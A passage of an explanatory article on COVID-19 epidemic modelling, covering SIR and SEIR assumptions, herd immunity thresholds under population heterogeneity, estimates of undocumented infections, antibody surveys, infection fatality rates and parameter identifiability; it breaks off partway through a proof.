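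Brett and Rohani (2020), in *Transmission dynamics reveal the impracticality of COVID-19 herd immunity strategies*, simulated the United Kingdom trying to reach herd immunity through infection without overwhelming its hospitals. This would have been hard in practice because the government would have had to keep adjusting restrictions for a long time, and the right level depended heavily on quantities that nobody knew well.

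### What "removed" means

In an SIR model, people are removed when they can no longer infect anyone. Some have died, and others may still be very ill. *Projecting the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 through the postpandemic period* (Kissler, Tedijanto and colleagues, 2020) uses an average infectious period of five days, but an average hospital stay of 16 days for patients who need critical care. Someone who tests positive and stays alone at home is also effectively removed, whether or not they feel better. The recovery rate therefore depends on testing and isolation as well as on biology.

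Official counts of recovered patients differed from the model's recovered compartment because they covered only confirmed cases and recorded recovery when an authority declared it, which might be at discharge, after a negative test or after a fixed number of days. A modeller who estimated γ from these counts would usually overestimate the infectious period.

Huang and colleagues used counts of reported cases and recoveries to criticise SIR and SEIR models. In China, South Korea and Italy, reported recoveries followed reported cases by about 10 to 20 days, but in the models' equations the number of removals each day depends only on how many people are infectious that day. They called this "instantaneous recovery" and proposed setting removals equal to the number of new infections a fixed number of days earlier. The phrase is misleading, because people in an SIR model stay infectious for 1/γ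 days on average. The delay in the data also runs from a positive test to an official recovery, which is a different period from the one γ describes. But the criticism identifies a weakness in how these models distribute recovery times.

### How the recovery rate turns growth into R0

Early in an outbreak, modellers often estimate R0 indirectly from the growth rate. A direct estimate needs detailed knowledge of the disease, as *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* explains. In an SEIR model with almost everyone susceptible, E and I both grow at the same rate r, and the equations then give:

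R0 = (1 + r/σ) × (1 + r/γ)

Suppose cases double every three days, so that r is 0.231. With a three-day latent period, the first bracket is 1.69. The second is 2.16 if people are infectious for five days and 3.31 if they are infectious for ten. The results are very different, although all three rows of this table match the same growth in cases:

| Latent period | Infectious period | R0 | Herd immunity threshold |
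|---|---|---|---|
| None (SIR model) | 5 days | 2.2 | 54% |
| 3 days | 5 days | 3.6 | 73% |
| 3 days | 10 days | 5.6 | 82% |

If the epidemic doubles every three days, a longer infectious period implies a higher R0. More of each person's infections happen late, so each person must infect more people in total to maintain that growth rate. Modellers cannot tell from the early growth in cases which infectious period is right, so they need other evidence, such as contact tracing.

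According to Huang and colleagues, Imperial's report of 30 March 2020 implied an R0 of about 4 for the European countries it studied, up from 2.4 two weeks before. This increase raises the herd immunity threshold from 58% to 75%.

### Exponentially distributed durations

A constant recovery rate means that a person still infectious on day ten is as likely to recover that day as a person on day one, so infectious periods follow an exponential distribution. If the average is five days, 18% of people stop being infectious within a day, and 14% are still infectious after ten. Real infectious periods for COVID-19 cluster more closely around the average. Kermack and McKendrick's original theory could account for this because it included infectiousness that varied with the time since infection. The three SIR equations are a special case of that theory that is easier to solve.

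Assuming exponentially distributed durations mostly affects timing. For the same R0 and average durations, an epidemic grows faster if everyone's latent and infectious periods are close to the average. Kissler and colleagues tested this with a policy that switched distancing on when infections reached a threshold, to keep the number of critical-care patients from exceeding the number of free beds. With exponential durations, the policy worked if distancing began at 35 cases per 10,000 people. With durations closer to the average, distancing had to begin at 25 per 10,000 and be used more often.

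It also changes the estimate of R0. If everyone modelled in the table above had a latent period of exactly three days, a three-day doubling time would give an R0 of 3.4 instead of 3.6 for an infectious period of exactly five days, and 5.1 instead of 5.6 for one of exactly ten. The general formula in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* works for any distribution of the time between one person's infection and the infections they cause. For a given R0, however, the threshold and final size don't depend on the distribution.

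### Constant contact rates

With a constant β, an epidemic with an R0 above one can start to decline only when it reaches the herd immunity threshold. COVID-19's first waves declined much earlier. Huang and colleagues cite a Chinese survey that found antibodies in 4.43% of people in Wuhan, less than a tenth of any threshold in the table above. People had changed how often they met, whether under official orders or by choice.

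Modellers deal with this by letting β change over time. To simulate distancing, Kissler and colleagues reduced R0 by up to 60%, starting two weeks after the epidemic took hold and lasting from four weeks to indefinitely. When distancing was temporary and transmission did not vary by season, infections always rose again after it ended. Longer and stricter distancing did not always help. With an R0 of 2.2, a 60% reduction lowers the effective number to 0.88, so infections fall. After 20 weeks of this, almost nobody was immune, and the later peak was nearly as high as in an epidemic without any distancing. If transmission also increased in winter, the later peak could be higher than it would have been without distancing.

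They then simulated distancing that started when infections were high and stopped when they were low. Critical-care demand kept rising for about three weeks after each period of distancing began, so a government that waited until wards were full would have acted too late. With the number of US critical-care beds at the time and no vaccine or better treatment, distancing might have been necessary for 25% to 75% of the time until 2022, depending on R0 and the seasons. With twice as many beds, immunity built up faster and distancing could have ended by early to mid-2021.

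In these simulations the modellers choose when β changes. People may also respond to the epidemic by meeting less when infections are high. *The complex interplay between risk tolerance and the spread of infectious diseases* models this response. With an R0 of 2, the final-size equation gives a final size of 80% of the population. If enough people take effective precautions, the final size in the model falls to the herd immunity threshold of 50%, and further precautions cannot lower it. The overshoot disappears because the epidemic slows before it reaches the threshold.

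### Even mixing

The term βSI treats any two people as equally likely to meet, and all susceptible people as equally likely to catch the virus. But someone who serves hundreds of customers a day is more likely both to catch the virus and to pass it on than someone who works alone. Such people tend to catch it early. Their immunity then protects others more than the immunity of people picked at random would, so the epidemic starts to decline sooner.

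The formula 1 − 1/R0 gives the correct herd immunity threshold for random vaccination. *Key Questions for Modelling COVID-19 Exit Strategies* (2020) noted that differences between people lower the threshold when immunity comes from infection, but that nobody yet knew by how much for COVID-19.

In *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020) modelled an example population of six age groups, using contact rates between the groups from a survey. They also gave a quarter of each age group half the normal number of contacts and another quarter twice the normal number.

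To find the threshold, they reduced all contacts by the same proportion, let the epidemic run to its end, then restored normal contacts and checked whether a second epidemic could start. The threshold is the share of people infected under the strictest restrictions after which no second epidemic could start.

| Population | R0 = 2.0 | R0 = 2.5 | R0 = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mixing | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
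| Age groups | 46.0% | 55.8% | 62.5% |
| Activity levels | 37.7% | 46.3% | 52.5% |
| Both | 34.6% | 43.0% | 49.1% |

Activity made more difference than age. In the version of the model that included both, with an R0 of 2.5, 78% of highly active teenagers had caught the virus by the time the population reached the threshold, compared with 15% of the least active people over 60.

Britton and colleagues also simulated restrictions lasting from 15 March to 30 June. The strictest restrictions led to a clear second wave and to more infections overall than moderate ones, because the epidemic was further from over when the strict restrictions ended. Britton and colleagues presented the 43% figure as an illustration, not as a best estimate. They chose the activity levels arbitrarily and assumed that each person's level never changed.

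Gabriela Gomes and colleagues let susceptibility, or the number of contacts, vary continuously from person to person. Montalbán, Corder and Gomes (2022), in *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection*, set out the mathematics. They describe the variation with a coefficient ν, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If the trait follows a gamma distribution, a common shape for skewed quantities, the thresholds are:

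susceptibility varies: 1 − (1/R0)^(1/(1 + ν²))

contacts vary: 1 − (1/R0)^(1/(1 + 2ν²))

If ν is zero, both formulas reduce to 1 − 1/R0. Variation in contacts lowers the threshold more because it affects both catching the virus and passing it on. With an R0 of 2.5, the thresholds are 37% and 26% when ν is 1, and 17% and 10% when ν is 2.

Britton's three activity levels have a ν of about 0.48. With this value, the formula for contacts gives 46%, which matches the table's figure for activity levels. The two groups therefore agreed on the mathematics, and their results differ because they assumed different amounts of variation. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, an opinion paper, cites a model of varying contacts with a threshold of 10% to 25% at an R0 of 3. The formula gives that range only if ν is between about 1.2 and 2.2, several times the variation in Britton's example.

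### The replies to the low thresholds

*Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic*, by Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues (2021), was the main reply. They accepted that variation lowers the threshold but distinguished lasting differences between people from temporary ones. Someone who goes to several parties in one week is more likely to catch the virus and, about five days later, to pass it on. A month later the same person may stay home while someone else goes out. Temporary differences can therefore help end a wave, but the protection fades as people's habits change.

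Tkachenko and colleagues measured the combined effect with an "immunity factor", λ, which makes the threshold 1 − (1/R0)^(1/λ). With even mixing, λ is 1. They estimated a λ of 4 to 5 from the first wave in New York City, Chicago and the US states, but only about 2 for the lasting differences. If R0 is 2.5, a wave would stop when 20% of people had caught the virus with a λ of 4, while lasting herd immunity, with a λ of 2, would require 37%. The estimate of 4 to 5 is less certain because it comes from a period when people were also changing their behaviour. Correcting for changes in mobility lowered the New York figure from 4.5 to 4.1, but mobility data do not record precautions such as masks.

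They also simulated ending all restrictions on 15 June 2020. With even mixing, the simulated second wave killed about 35,000 more people in New York and 12,800 in Chicago. With a λ of 5, there was no second wave in either city. The real cities had no second wave that summer either, but this was a weak test because people kept wearing masks and avoiding contact. Second waves reached both cities in late autumn.

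In a later paper, *Stochastic social behavior coupled to COVID-19 dynamics leads to waves*, Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues (2021) simulated people whose social activity rises and falls around a personal average over about a month. As less active people become more active, the virus spreads to new people, and the first wave is followed by a long plateau or further waves. They note that even the places with the worst first waves gained no lasting protection.

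By 1 May 2020, a model from Sweden's public health agency had estimated that 26% of people in the Stockholm region had caught the virus. According to *An Ultrametric Random Walk Model for Disease Spread*, Swedish officials expected the country to approach herd immunity that month. But Carlsson and colleagues report that antibody tests in Stockholm indicated that only about 11% had been infected after the first wave, and around 22% after the second.

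Carlsson and colleagues see the low first figure as a sign that standard models overestimate epidemics, partly because they ignore differences in susceptibility. They show that a population with such differences behaves almost like a uniform one in which a fraction θ is immune from the start, with a threshold of (1 − θ)(1 − 1/R0). Modellers therefore need to estimate only one extra number. But they acknowledge that voluntary caution could also explain Sweden's numbers. The second wave is a stronger objection to very low thresholds, since 11% did not protect Stockholm through the winter.

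### Age groups and simulated individuals

An age-structured model replaces the single β with a table of contact rates between age groups. A table for six groups has 36 entries, which modellers usually take from surveys of people's contacts. Modellers also need the size of each group and, if age affects transmission, separate values for susceptibility and infectiousness. R0 becomes the factor by which infections multiply from one round of transmission to the next, once the mix of ages among cases has settled. Converting a growth rate into a reproduction number becomes harder. *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* shows that the result depends on contact patterns as well as the timing of transmission.

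An individual-based model simulates each person separately and assigns them a household and perhaps a school or workplace. It needs data on the sizes of these places, on travel, and on how easily the virus spreads in each setting. Imperial's CovidSim, a model of this type, projected that 81% of people would catch the virus with an R0 of 2.4 and no intervention. The final-size equation gives 88% for the same R0.

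These details may not capture the differences that matter most. Britton and colleagues observed that some complex models divide people by age and location but treat everyone within a category as equally sociable. Such models leave out differences in sociability, which lowered the threshold most in the example Britton and colleagues used.

### Lasting immunity

People never leave the removed group in an SIR model, so the epidemic ends for good unless births or migration supply new susceptible people. A SEIRS model lets immunity wear off by moving people back from R to S:

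dS/dt = −βSI + ωR

dR/dt = γI − ωR

Here ω is one divided by the average duration of immunity. Infections can then settle at a level where new cases balance the loss of immunity. With an R0 of 2.4, a five-day infectious period and 40 weeks of immunity, about 75% of the population would catch the virus each year. With two years of immunity, about 29% would. The duration of immunity barely affects the first wave, so modellers could not have estimated it from case counts in spring 2020.

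Kissler and colleagues looked for evidence in two related coronaviruses that cause common colds, OC43 and HKU1. They used laboratory tests and doctor visits for flu-like illness to estimate the weekly spread of both in the United States from 2014 to 2019. A SEIRS model fitted these data well with about 45 weeks of immunity and an R0 that rose from 1.7 in summer to 2.2 in winter. Infection with either virus also gave some protection against the other.

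They then added SARS-CoV-2 to the model as a third virus and varied what they did not know:

- With about 40 weeks of immunity, outbreaks tended to return every year.
- With two years of immunity, they tended to return every second year.
- With permanent immunity, the virus could disappear for five years or more after a major outbreak.
- With two years of immunity and mild protection from the common-cold viruses, it could seem to die out and then return as late as 2024.

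These were scenario projections, and Kissler and colleagues called for repeated antibody surveys to find out which was closest to reality. They did conclude that winter outbreaks would probably recur if immunity faded as it does for the related viruses.

Reinfection later ruled out permanent immunity. It became common after the Omicron variant began to spread in late 2021, because earlier infection protected people much less against catching it. The virus kept circulating, as the scenarios with temporary immunity had projected. But Kissler's model represented a single unchanging virus whose R0 varied with the seasons, so it could not produce a wave caused by a new variant. Cohen, Spiro and Viboud (2022), in *Projecting the SARS-CoV-2 transition from pandemicity to endemicity*, therefore consider both waning immunity and the evolution of the virus. In a SEIRS model, a variant that escapes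 immunity moves many people from R back to S within weeks, and one that spreads more easily also raises β. A modeller can simulate both changes once the variant has appeared, but cannot use the equations to predict when it will appear.

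## Estimating infections that were never counted

In spring 2020, nobody knew whether official counts had missed half of all infections or 98% of them. The more infections they had missed, the lower the infection fatality rate (IFR) and the less deadly the virus appeared. In Imperial's simulation without any intervention, 81% of people caught the virus, which would be about 267 million Americans. That many infections would cause about 2.1 million deaths with an IFR of 0.8%, but about 530,000 with an IFR of 0.2%.

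Estimates of how close a country was to herd immunity also depended on the ascertainment rate, the share of infections that were confirmed. If a country of 10 million people has 100,000 confirmed cases, an ascertainment rate of 10% means that a tenth of the population has been infected, while a rate of 2% means that half has, which is not far from the 58% threshold for an R0 of 2.4. The rate mattered more immediately to contact tracers, who start from a confirmed case and so can't follow up infections that begin with someone nobody has tested.

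### A model of 375 Chinese cities

Li, Pei and colleagues (2020) produced the best-known early estimate in *Substantial undocumented infection facilitates the rapid dissemination of novel coronavirus (SARS-CoV-2)*, published in *Science* on 16 March. Their SEIR-type model of 375 Chinese cities split the infectious people in each city into two groups. A share α of infections were documented, meaning the symptoms were severe enough for a doctor to confirm the infection, and the rest were undocumented. Documented people passed on the virus at rate β and undocumented people at rate μβ.

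Li and colleagues linked the cities in their model using daily numbers of travellers from phone-location data that Tencent had collected around the Lunar New Year of 2018. They matched these numbers to 2020 by the number of days before or after the holiday. Tencent's data contained 1.73 billion trips, but the transport ministry had reported 2.97 billion, so the model included a factor θ that scaled travel up. In the model, people with documented infections did not travel between cities, so people with undocumented infections carried the virus to new places.

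The average latent period and infectious period were also unknown, which made six parameters in total. Li and colleagues estimated them with an ensemble Kalman filter, a type of method that weather forecasters use to correct a running forecast with new observations. It works roughly as follows:

1. Run many copies of the model, each with different guesses for the parameters and for the number of hidden infections in each city.
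2. Move every copy forward and compare its predicted cases with the reported ones.
3. Shift each copy towards the reports. The shift is large if the copies disagree widely with each other, and small if the reports are noisy.
4. Adjust the hidden quantities too. If copies with a higher transmission rate came closer to the reports, raise the transmission rate in the others.

Li and colleagues passed through the data repeatedly, starting each time from the estimates of the previous pass.

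The case curve from one place provably cannot determine the ascertainment rate, but Li and colleagues also had information on how the virus spread between cities. A large hidden epidemic in Wuhan would send infected travellers to many cities early on, even if few of them were ever diagnosed. Li and colleagues credited the travel data and the large number of cities with allowing them to estimate α and μ separately.

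The table gives their estimates for the two weeks before China restricted travel on 23 January and for two overlapping periods afterwards, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Quantity | 10–23 January | 24 January–3 February | 24 January–8 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of infections documented (α) | 14% (10–18%) | 65% (60–69%) | 69% (65–72%) |
| Contagiousness of an undocumented infection relative to a documented one (μ) | 55% (46–62%) | 50% (37–69%) | 43% (31–61%) |
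| Rt | 2.38 (2.03–2.77) | 1.34 (1.10–1.67) | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) |

Before the restrictions, then, 86% of infections were undocumented, with an interval of 82% to 90%. The reproduction number in this model is the sum of a documented and an undocumented part, where D is the average infectious period:

R = αβD + (1 − α)μβD

With β estimated at 1.12 and D at 3.47 days, documented infections contribute 0.54 to the reproductive number and undocumented infections contribute 1.84. People with undocumented infections were only about half as contagious, but there were six times as many of them, so they caused about 77% of transmission. Li and colleagues got a similar figure by simulating the outbreak again with undocumented infections unable to spread. Documented cases fell by 79%, so they described undocumented infections as the source of 79% of documented cases.

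By the same formula, R would still have been 1.84 if officials had isolated every documented person before that person infected anyone, so the epidemic would have kept growing. Contact tracers could lower R further by finding undocumented infections among the contacts of documented people, but Li and colleagues concluded that full control would need a "radical increase" in the number of undocumented infections found and isolated.

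### How well the estimate holds up

Li and colleagues first tested their method on outbreaks simulated with the model, so that they knew the true parameters. The method recovered all six parameters. It could also distinguish an outbreak with many documented cases and weakly contagious hidden ones from an outbreak with few documented cases and more contagious hidden ones. The estimates changed little when they varied the reporting delay from 6 to 10 days, changed the initial number of infections, and gave documented and hidden cases different infectious periods.

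These tests show that the method works if the model is right. But the model used a single ascertainment rate for all 375 cities over the full two weeks, and Wuhan, with its crowded hospitals, may well have missed a larger share of infections than a city watching for its first imported case. The intervals don't account for this error. The one check from outside the model, the infection rate among foreigners evacuated from Wuhan, agreed with Li and colleagues' estimate.

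The total number of infections was much less certain than the share documented. Li and colleagues estimated 16,829 infections in China between 10 and 23 January, with a range of 3,797 to 30,271. Only 801 documented cases date from before the restrictions, about 5% of that total and well below the estimated documented share of 14%. Delay in confirming cases probably explains most of the difference, because the epidemic was growing quickly and the best fit had nine days between the start of infectiousness and confirmation.

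The jump in the estimated share of infections that were reported, from 14% to 65% after 23 January, is harder to trust. Testing did become faster and people more alert, but Li and colleagues warned that these conditions kept changing, and they had fitted the two periods separately.

*Global prediction of unreported SARS-CoV2 infection from observed COVID-19 cases* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2020) fitted SIR models to reported cases, deaths and recoveries in many countries and US states. It estimated that officials in the median region found 7% of infections in the first week of the outbreak and 10% by 15 April. The intervals, 2% to 40% and 2% to 50%, include Li's 14% but also rates that would imply very different epidemics.

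The two groups measured different things when they estimated contagiousness, so their figures are not directly comparable. Chow and colleagues estimated that a known case was only 3% as infectious as an unknown one. Their known cases were people whose infections had already been confirmed, many of them in isolation. Li and colleagues estimated that known cases were nearly twice as infectious as unknown ones, but their documented group included the same kind of people before confirmation. With an infectious period of three and a half days and a nine-day delay before confirmation, these people would do nearly all their transmitting while still unconfirmed.

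### Working back from deaths

Another way to estimate infections, which requires no transmission model, is to divide deaths by the IFR. If 100 people die each day and the IFR is 0.7%, about 14,300 people were infected per day some three weeks earlier. An IFR of 1.4% would halve that estimate to about 7,100, and an IFR of 0.35% would double it to about 28,600.

Policymakers, however, want to know today's infections. In an epidemic that doubles every three days, infections double seven times in three weeks, which would turn 14,300 daily infections into 1.8 million. This calculation also assumes that everyone who dies does so exactly 21 days after infection, but the delay varies a lot. Among people who died in Spain's first wave, the median time from first symptoms to death was 12 days, and half died between 7 and 19 days after their first symptoms.

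Variation in the delay from infection to death matters when infections are growing, because recent infections greatly outnumber older ones and people who died unusually quickly make up a large share of today's deaths. The table compares a fixed delay with one that follows a gamma distribution with a mean of 21 days and a standard deviation of 9. Both columns assume 100 deaths a day and an infection fatality rate of 0.7%.

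| Trend in infections | New infections today, fixed delay | New infections today, varying delay |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3 days | 1,830,000 | 460,000 |
| Doubling every 7 days | 114,000 | 83,000 |
| Steady | 14,300 | 14,300 |
| Halving every 14 days | 5,100 | 4,500 |

All of these rows match the same number of deaths. To choose between them, a modeller has to assume that the trend has continued for the past three weeks, and a lockdown during that time would make the estimate far too high.

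McCulloh, Kiernan and Kent (2020) used this approach for all the US states in *Inferring True COVID19 Infection Rates From Deaths*. They drew an infection fatality rate (IFR) at random from a plausible range, used it to convert each death into a number of infections, and gave each infection a random date before the death. They repeated this 500 times. For New York State, they estimated that just over 2 million people, or 11% of the population, had caught the virus by early May, when confirmed cases amounted to 1.8% of the population. New infections had peaked in late March, but the state missed most symptomatic cases until mid-April.

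McCulloh and colleagues considered the method validated because a state survey of 15,000 people at grocery stores and community centres had found antibodies in 12.3%. The match is weaker support than it appears, because their range for New York was 4% to 29% and the central figure used an IFR of 1.3% from the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship with mostly older passengers. They also cited an estimate of 0.66% from China, which would have put the infected share at about 22%. The method also spreads infections too widely over time, because it gives each one a random delay even though the dates of death are already more spread out than the dates of infection.

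The larger difficulty is that back-calculation needs an IFR, and calculating one requires first counting the infections in at least one population. By late April researchers were trying to count them with blood tests.

### Antibody surveys

Most people develop antibodies within a few weeks of infection, whether or not they have symptoms. Researchers can therefore estimate how many people in a population have been infected by testing a random sample for antibodies.

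Spain ran one of the largest antibody surveys, ENE-COVID, inviting everyone in almost 36,000 households randomly selected from municipal records. *Prevalence of SARS-CoV-2 in Spain (ENE-COVID)* (2020) reports that 61,075 people took part between 27 April and 11 May, three quarters of those contacted. A finger-prick test found antibodies in 5.0% of them and a laboratory test in 4.6%. The share was above 10% around Madrid and below 3% on parts of the coast. About a third of people with antibodies had had no symptoms. Even among people who had had symptoms and tested positive on both antibody tests, fewer than one in five reported an earlier PCR test, the swab test that confirms a current infection.

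Stringhini, Wisniak and colleagues tested 2,766 people over five weeks in April and May for *Seroprevalence of anti-SARS-CoV-2 IgG antibodies in Geneva, Switzerland (SEROCoV-POP)*. They invited participants from an earlier representative health survey and members of their households. The weekly estimates of the share of people with antibodies were 4.8%, 8.5%, 10.9%, 6.6% and 10.8%. Each weekly sample had only a few hundred people, and the number who have ever caught the virus cannot fall by 40% in a week, so the drop in the fourth week must be mostly chance. Stringhini and colleagues estimated 11.6 infections for every confirmed case, which means that about 9% of infections were confirmed.

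The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a quicker method. According to HealthDay (2020), it tested blood left over from routine medical tests of 16,025 people in ten places between 23 March and 12 May. KQED reported that the share with antibodies ranged from 1% in the San Francisco Bay Area to 6.9% in New York City. Infections were 6 to 24 times the number of reported cases, an ascertainment rate of 4% to 17%, according to Johns Hopkins' review of the study, *Seroprevalence of Antibodies to SARS-CoV-2 in 10 Sites in the United States*.

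People who had blood taken during a lockdown were not a random sample of Americans, and the CDC could correct only for differences such as age and sex. The New York samples were also taken at the start of the period, when many infected people had not yet developed antibodies. The state's own survey in late April suggested that about one in five people in the city had been infected.

These results support Li's main conclusion that officials were missing most infections. They don't confirm the 14% figure, which Li and colleagues expected to differ between countries with different testing. The results also showed that herd immunity was a long way off. *Estimated SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence in the US as of September 2020* (Bajema, Wiegand and colleagues, 2020), a much larger CDC survey that summer, found antibodies in fewer than 10% of people in 42 of the 49 states and territories with estimates.

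### False positives in Santa Clara

On 3 and 4 April 2020, Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues tested 3,330 people recruited through Facebook advertisements (*COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, 2020). Fifty tested positive, or 1.5%. After adjusting for the accuracy of the test and for differences between the volunteers and the county's population, they estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of the county had been infected, or 48,000 to 81,000 people. That was 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. They projected about 100 deaths among those infected, which gave an IFR of 0.12% to 0.2%.

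Critics objected first to the treatment of false positives. Two numbers describe an antibody test. Sensitivity is the share of previously infected people who test positive, and specificity is the share of never-infected people who test negative. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, give the standard correction:

true share infected = (share testing positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

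If the test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%, then the 1.5% of participants who tested positive in Santa Clara would give an estimate of 1.3% infected. If the specificity was 98.5%, the estimate would fall to zero, because false positives alone would account for all 50 positive results. Bendavid and colleagues had combined the manufacturer's checks with their own and found 2 false positives among 401 samples from people who had never been infected. That is a specificity of 99.5%, but with so few samples the true value could have been as low as 98.3%.

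The same correction makes little difference in Spain. The laboratory test's specificity was about 99.3%, slightly worse than the central estimate for the Santa Clara test, but 4.9% of Spaniards tested positive over the whole survey. The correction reduces this to 4.7%.

Gelman and Carpenter reanalysed the Santa Clara results with the full uncertainty about the test included, and got a 95% interval of 0% to 1.8% for prevalence in the sample. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) used a different method and also found the data inconclusive. Statisticians interviewed for The Stanford Daily's *Stanford study finds COVID-19 cases were undercounted 50- to 85-fold* (2020) found that the original calculation included an erroneous extra division, which made the intervals too narrow.

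Critics also worried that people who had recently been ill were more likely to answer the study's advertisement, because tests were hard to get in early April. Bendavid and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, but noted that the sample might also favour healthy people, since participants had to be well enough to drive to a test site. No one could tell which effect was larger. Weighting the sample by sex, ethnicity and postcode nearly doubled the estimate but did not correct for either effect.

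The final version of the study, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), combined 14 assessments of the test's specificity, which narrowed it to between 99.2% and 99.7%. The estimated share infected was 1.2% (0.7% to 1.8%) before weighting and 2.8% (1.3% to 4.2%) after it. Both intervals exclude zero, but Gelman and Carpenter had criticised an earlier revision for assuming that the test performed equally well in every assessment. When they let its accuracy vary moderately between assessments, the interval was 0.1% to 2.1%.

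The final version therefore addressed much of the objection about false positives but not the one about volunteers. About 1,200 cases had been confirmed by then, so the unweighted estimate implies about 19 infections per confirmed case, which is within the CDC's range for other places, while the weighted estimate implies about 44. Dividing the projected 100 deaths by the two infection totals gives an IFR of 0.4% or 0.2%, so the choice of weights alone could make the disease appear half as deadly.

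### Estimates of the infection fatality rate

False positives inflate the number of infections most where few people have been infected, which makes the IFR look too low. *COVID-19, infection fatality rate (IFR) implied by the serology, antibody, testing* lists nine early estimates. Four came from places where 3% to 6% of people had antibodies, and put the IFR at 0.16% to 0.21%. In New York City, where 21% had antibodies, the estimate was 0.85%. The Netherlands was an exception, with 3% and an IFR of 0.63%, but the pattern is a reason to give more weight to estimates from places with large outbreaks.

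Spain had a large outbreak and a random sample. *Infection fatality risk for SARS-CoV-2 in community dwelling population of Spain* (Pastor-Barriuso, Pérez-Gómez and colleagues, 2020) estimated 2.3 million infections by 22 June. Dividing the 19,228 confirmed COVID-19 deaths by this number gives an IFR of 0.83%. Using excess deaths instead, meaning deaths from any cause above the number expected for the time of year, gives 1.07%. Confirmed deaths leave out people who died without being tested, and excess deaths include some people who died of other causes, so the true IFR probably lies between the two.

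These figures exclude care homes, which the survey did not cover. Almost 20,000 of Spain's 44,459 excess deaths were among care-home residents with confirmed or suspected COVID-19, so the IFR for the whole country was higher. The IFR also rose with age. Fewer than 0.1% of infected people under 50 died, compared with 12% to 16% of infected men aged 80 or over and 5% to 6% of infected women of that age. A modeller who applied Spain's average IFR to a much younger population would overestimate deaths when starting from infections, or underestimate infections when starting from deaths.

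Researchers have continued to revise the early figures. *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence in Barcelona and Catalonia (Spain) after the 2020 lockdown* reports antibodies in 11.7% of people in Barcelona province in July 2020, compared with 7.0% in ENE-COVID's first round. If the higher figure is right, the same number of deaths implies an IFR about 40% lower for the province, although the two surveys are not directly comparable, according to the paper. Gelman and Vehtari's notebook *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* (2022, last revised in March 2026) uses the Santa Clara data to teach how to build a statistical model in stages.

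### Random-sample swab tests

Antibody tests detect past infections. To measure current ones, the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistics agency, began visiting randomly chosen households in England in late April 2020 and testing people with PCR swabs, whether or not they felt ill. It first estimated that about 148,000 people in England outside hospitals and care homes (95% interval 94,000 to 222,000), or 0.27%, had the virus at any one time between 27 April and 10 May.

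Imperial College and the polling company Ipsos MORI ran a second survey, REACT-1, which sent swabs to people chosen at random from family doctors' patient lists. In the first round, in May, 159 of about 120,600 swabs were positive, or 0.13%. Chance would typically change that count by no more than about 25 in either direction, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.11% to 0.15%. False positives cast little doubt on the upper limit, because even if all 159 results had been wrong, the false-positive rate would have been only 0.13%, less than a tenth of the rate that could have explained every positive in Santa Clara.

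The surveys used purely statistical inference from a sample to a population. They needed no contact rate, infectious period or IFR, so mechanistic models are not the only way to measure hidden infection. The surveys also required fewer assumptions than Li's model, but they needed tens of thousands of spare tests. No country had those in January, when Li's model could already work with 801 reported cases.

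Converting the result into new infections per day requires knowing how long infected people keep testing positive. If the average is 10 days, the ONS figure of 148,000 means roughly 14,800 new infections a day, and if it is 20 days, about 7,400. Researchers can measure this duration by swabbing the same people repeatedly, as the ONS did when it returned to the households in its sample.

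## Checking whether the data can determine the answer

Where no survey had counted infections, modellers had to infer them from reported cases and deaths. They tried different values for the unknown parameters, such as the contact rate, and kept the values that best reproduced those counts. This works only if other values fit noticeably worse. In 2020 very different values often fitted equally well, so a close match between model and data was weak evidence that the chosen values were right.

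A parameter is *structurally identifiable* if a modeller could work out its value from complete, error-free measurements. It is *practically identifiable* if the modeller can estimate it with useful accuracy from the data that exist, which contain errors and stop at today's date. *Practical identifiability and parameter estimation of compartmental epidemiological models* (Chen, Rapti and colleagues, 2024) explains that more or better data can solve a practical identifiability problem, but solving a structural one requires changing the model or measuring something else.

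### Two epidemics with the same early growth

At the start of an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and the SIR equation for infectious people becomes:

dI/dt = (β − γ)I

The early curve therefore reveals only the difference β − γ, which many pairs of values share. The table compares two of them.

| | Epidemic A | Epidemic B |
|---|---|---|
| β (per day) | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| γ (per day) | 0.25 | 0.10 |
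| Average infectious period | 4 days | 10 days |
| Early growth rate | 20% a day | 20% a day |
| R0 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Share infectious at the peak | 12% | 30% |
| Final size | 73% | 94% |
| Growth rate if people halve their contacts early on | −2.5% a day | +5% a day |

Halving contacts would stop epidemic A but only slow epidemic B, yet case counts in the two epidemics would look the same on the day the government decided.

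Complete and error-free data on the whole epidemic would determine both parameters, so the problem is a practical one. Growth slows as susceptible people run out, and it slows sooner in epidemic A. But when 1% of the population is infectious, the growth rate is still about 19.0% a day in epidemic A and 19.5% in the other. Nobody could detect that gap in real case counts. The difference would be obvious by the peak, but hospitals would have needed the beds before then.

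### One case curve, many epidemics

If the contact rate β were constant, a perfect case curve would determine the ascertainment rate, because how growth slows depends on the number of infections per reported case. In 2020, however, people changed how often they met, so modellers let β vary over time. If β can take any value on any day, the ascertainment rate is structurally unidentifiable.

To prove this, let c(t) be the reported new cases per day as a share of the population, and assume that the recovery rate γ is known.

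1. Choose any ascertainment rate α. New infections are then c(t)/α a day. Scale the number of people infectious at the start in the same way.
2. Subtract the running total of infections from the share susceptible at the start. This gives S(t).
3. Solve dI/dt = c(t)/α − γI. This gives I(t).
4. Set the contact rate to β(t) = c(t) / (α × S(t) × I(t)).

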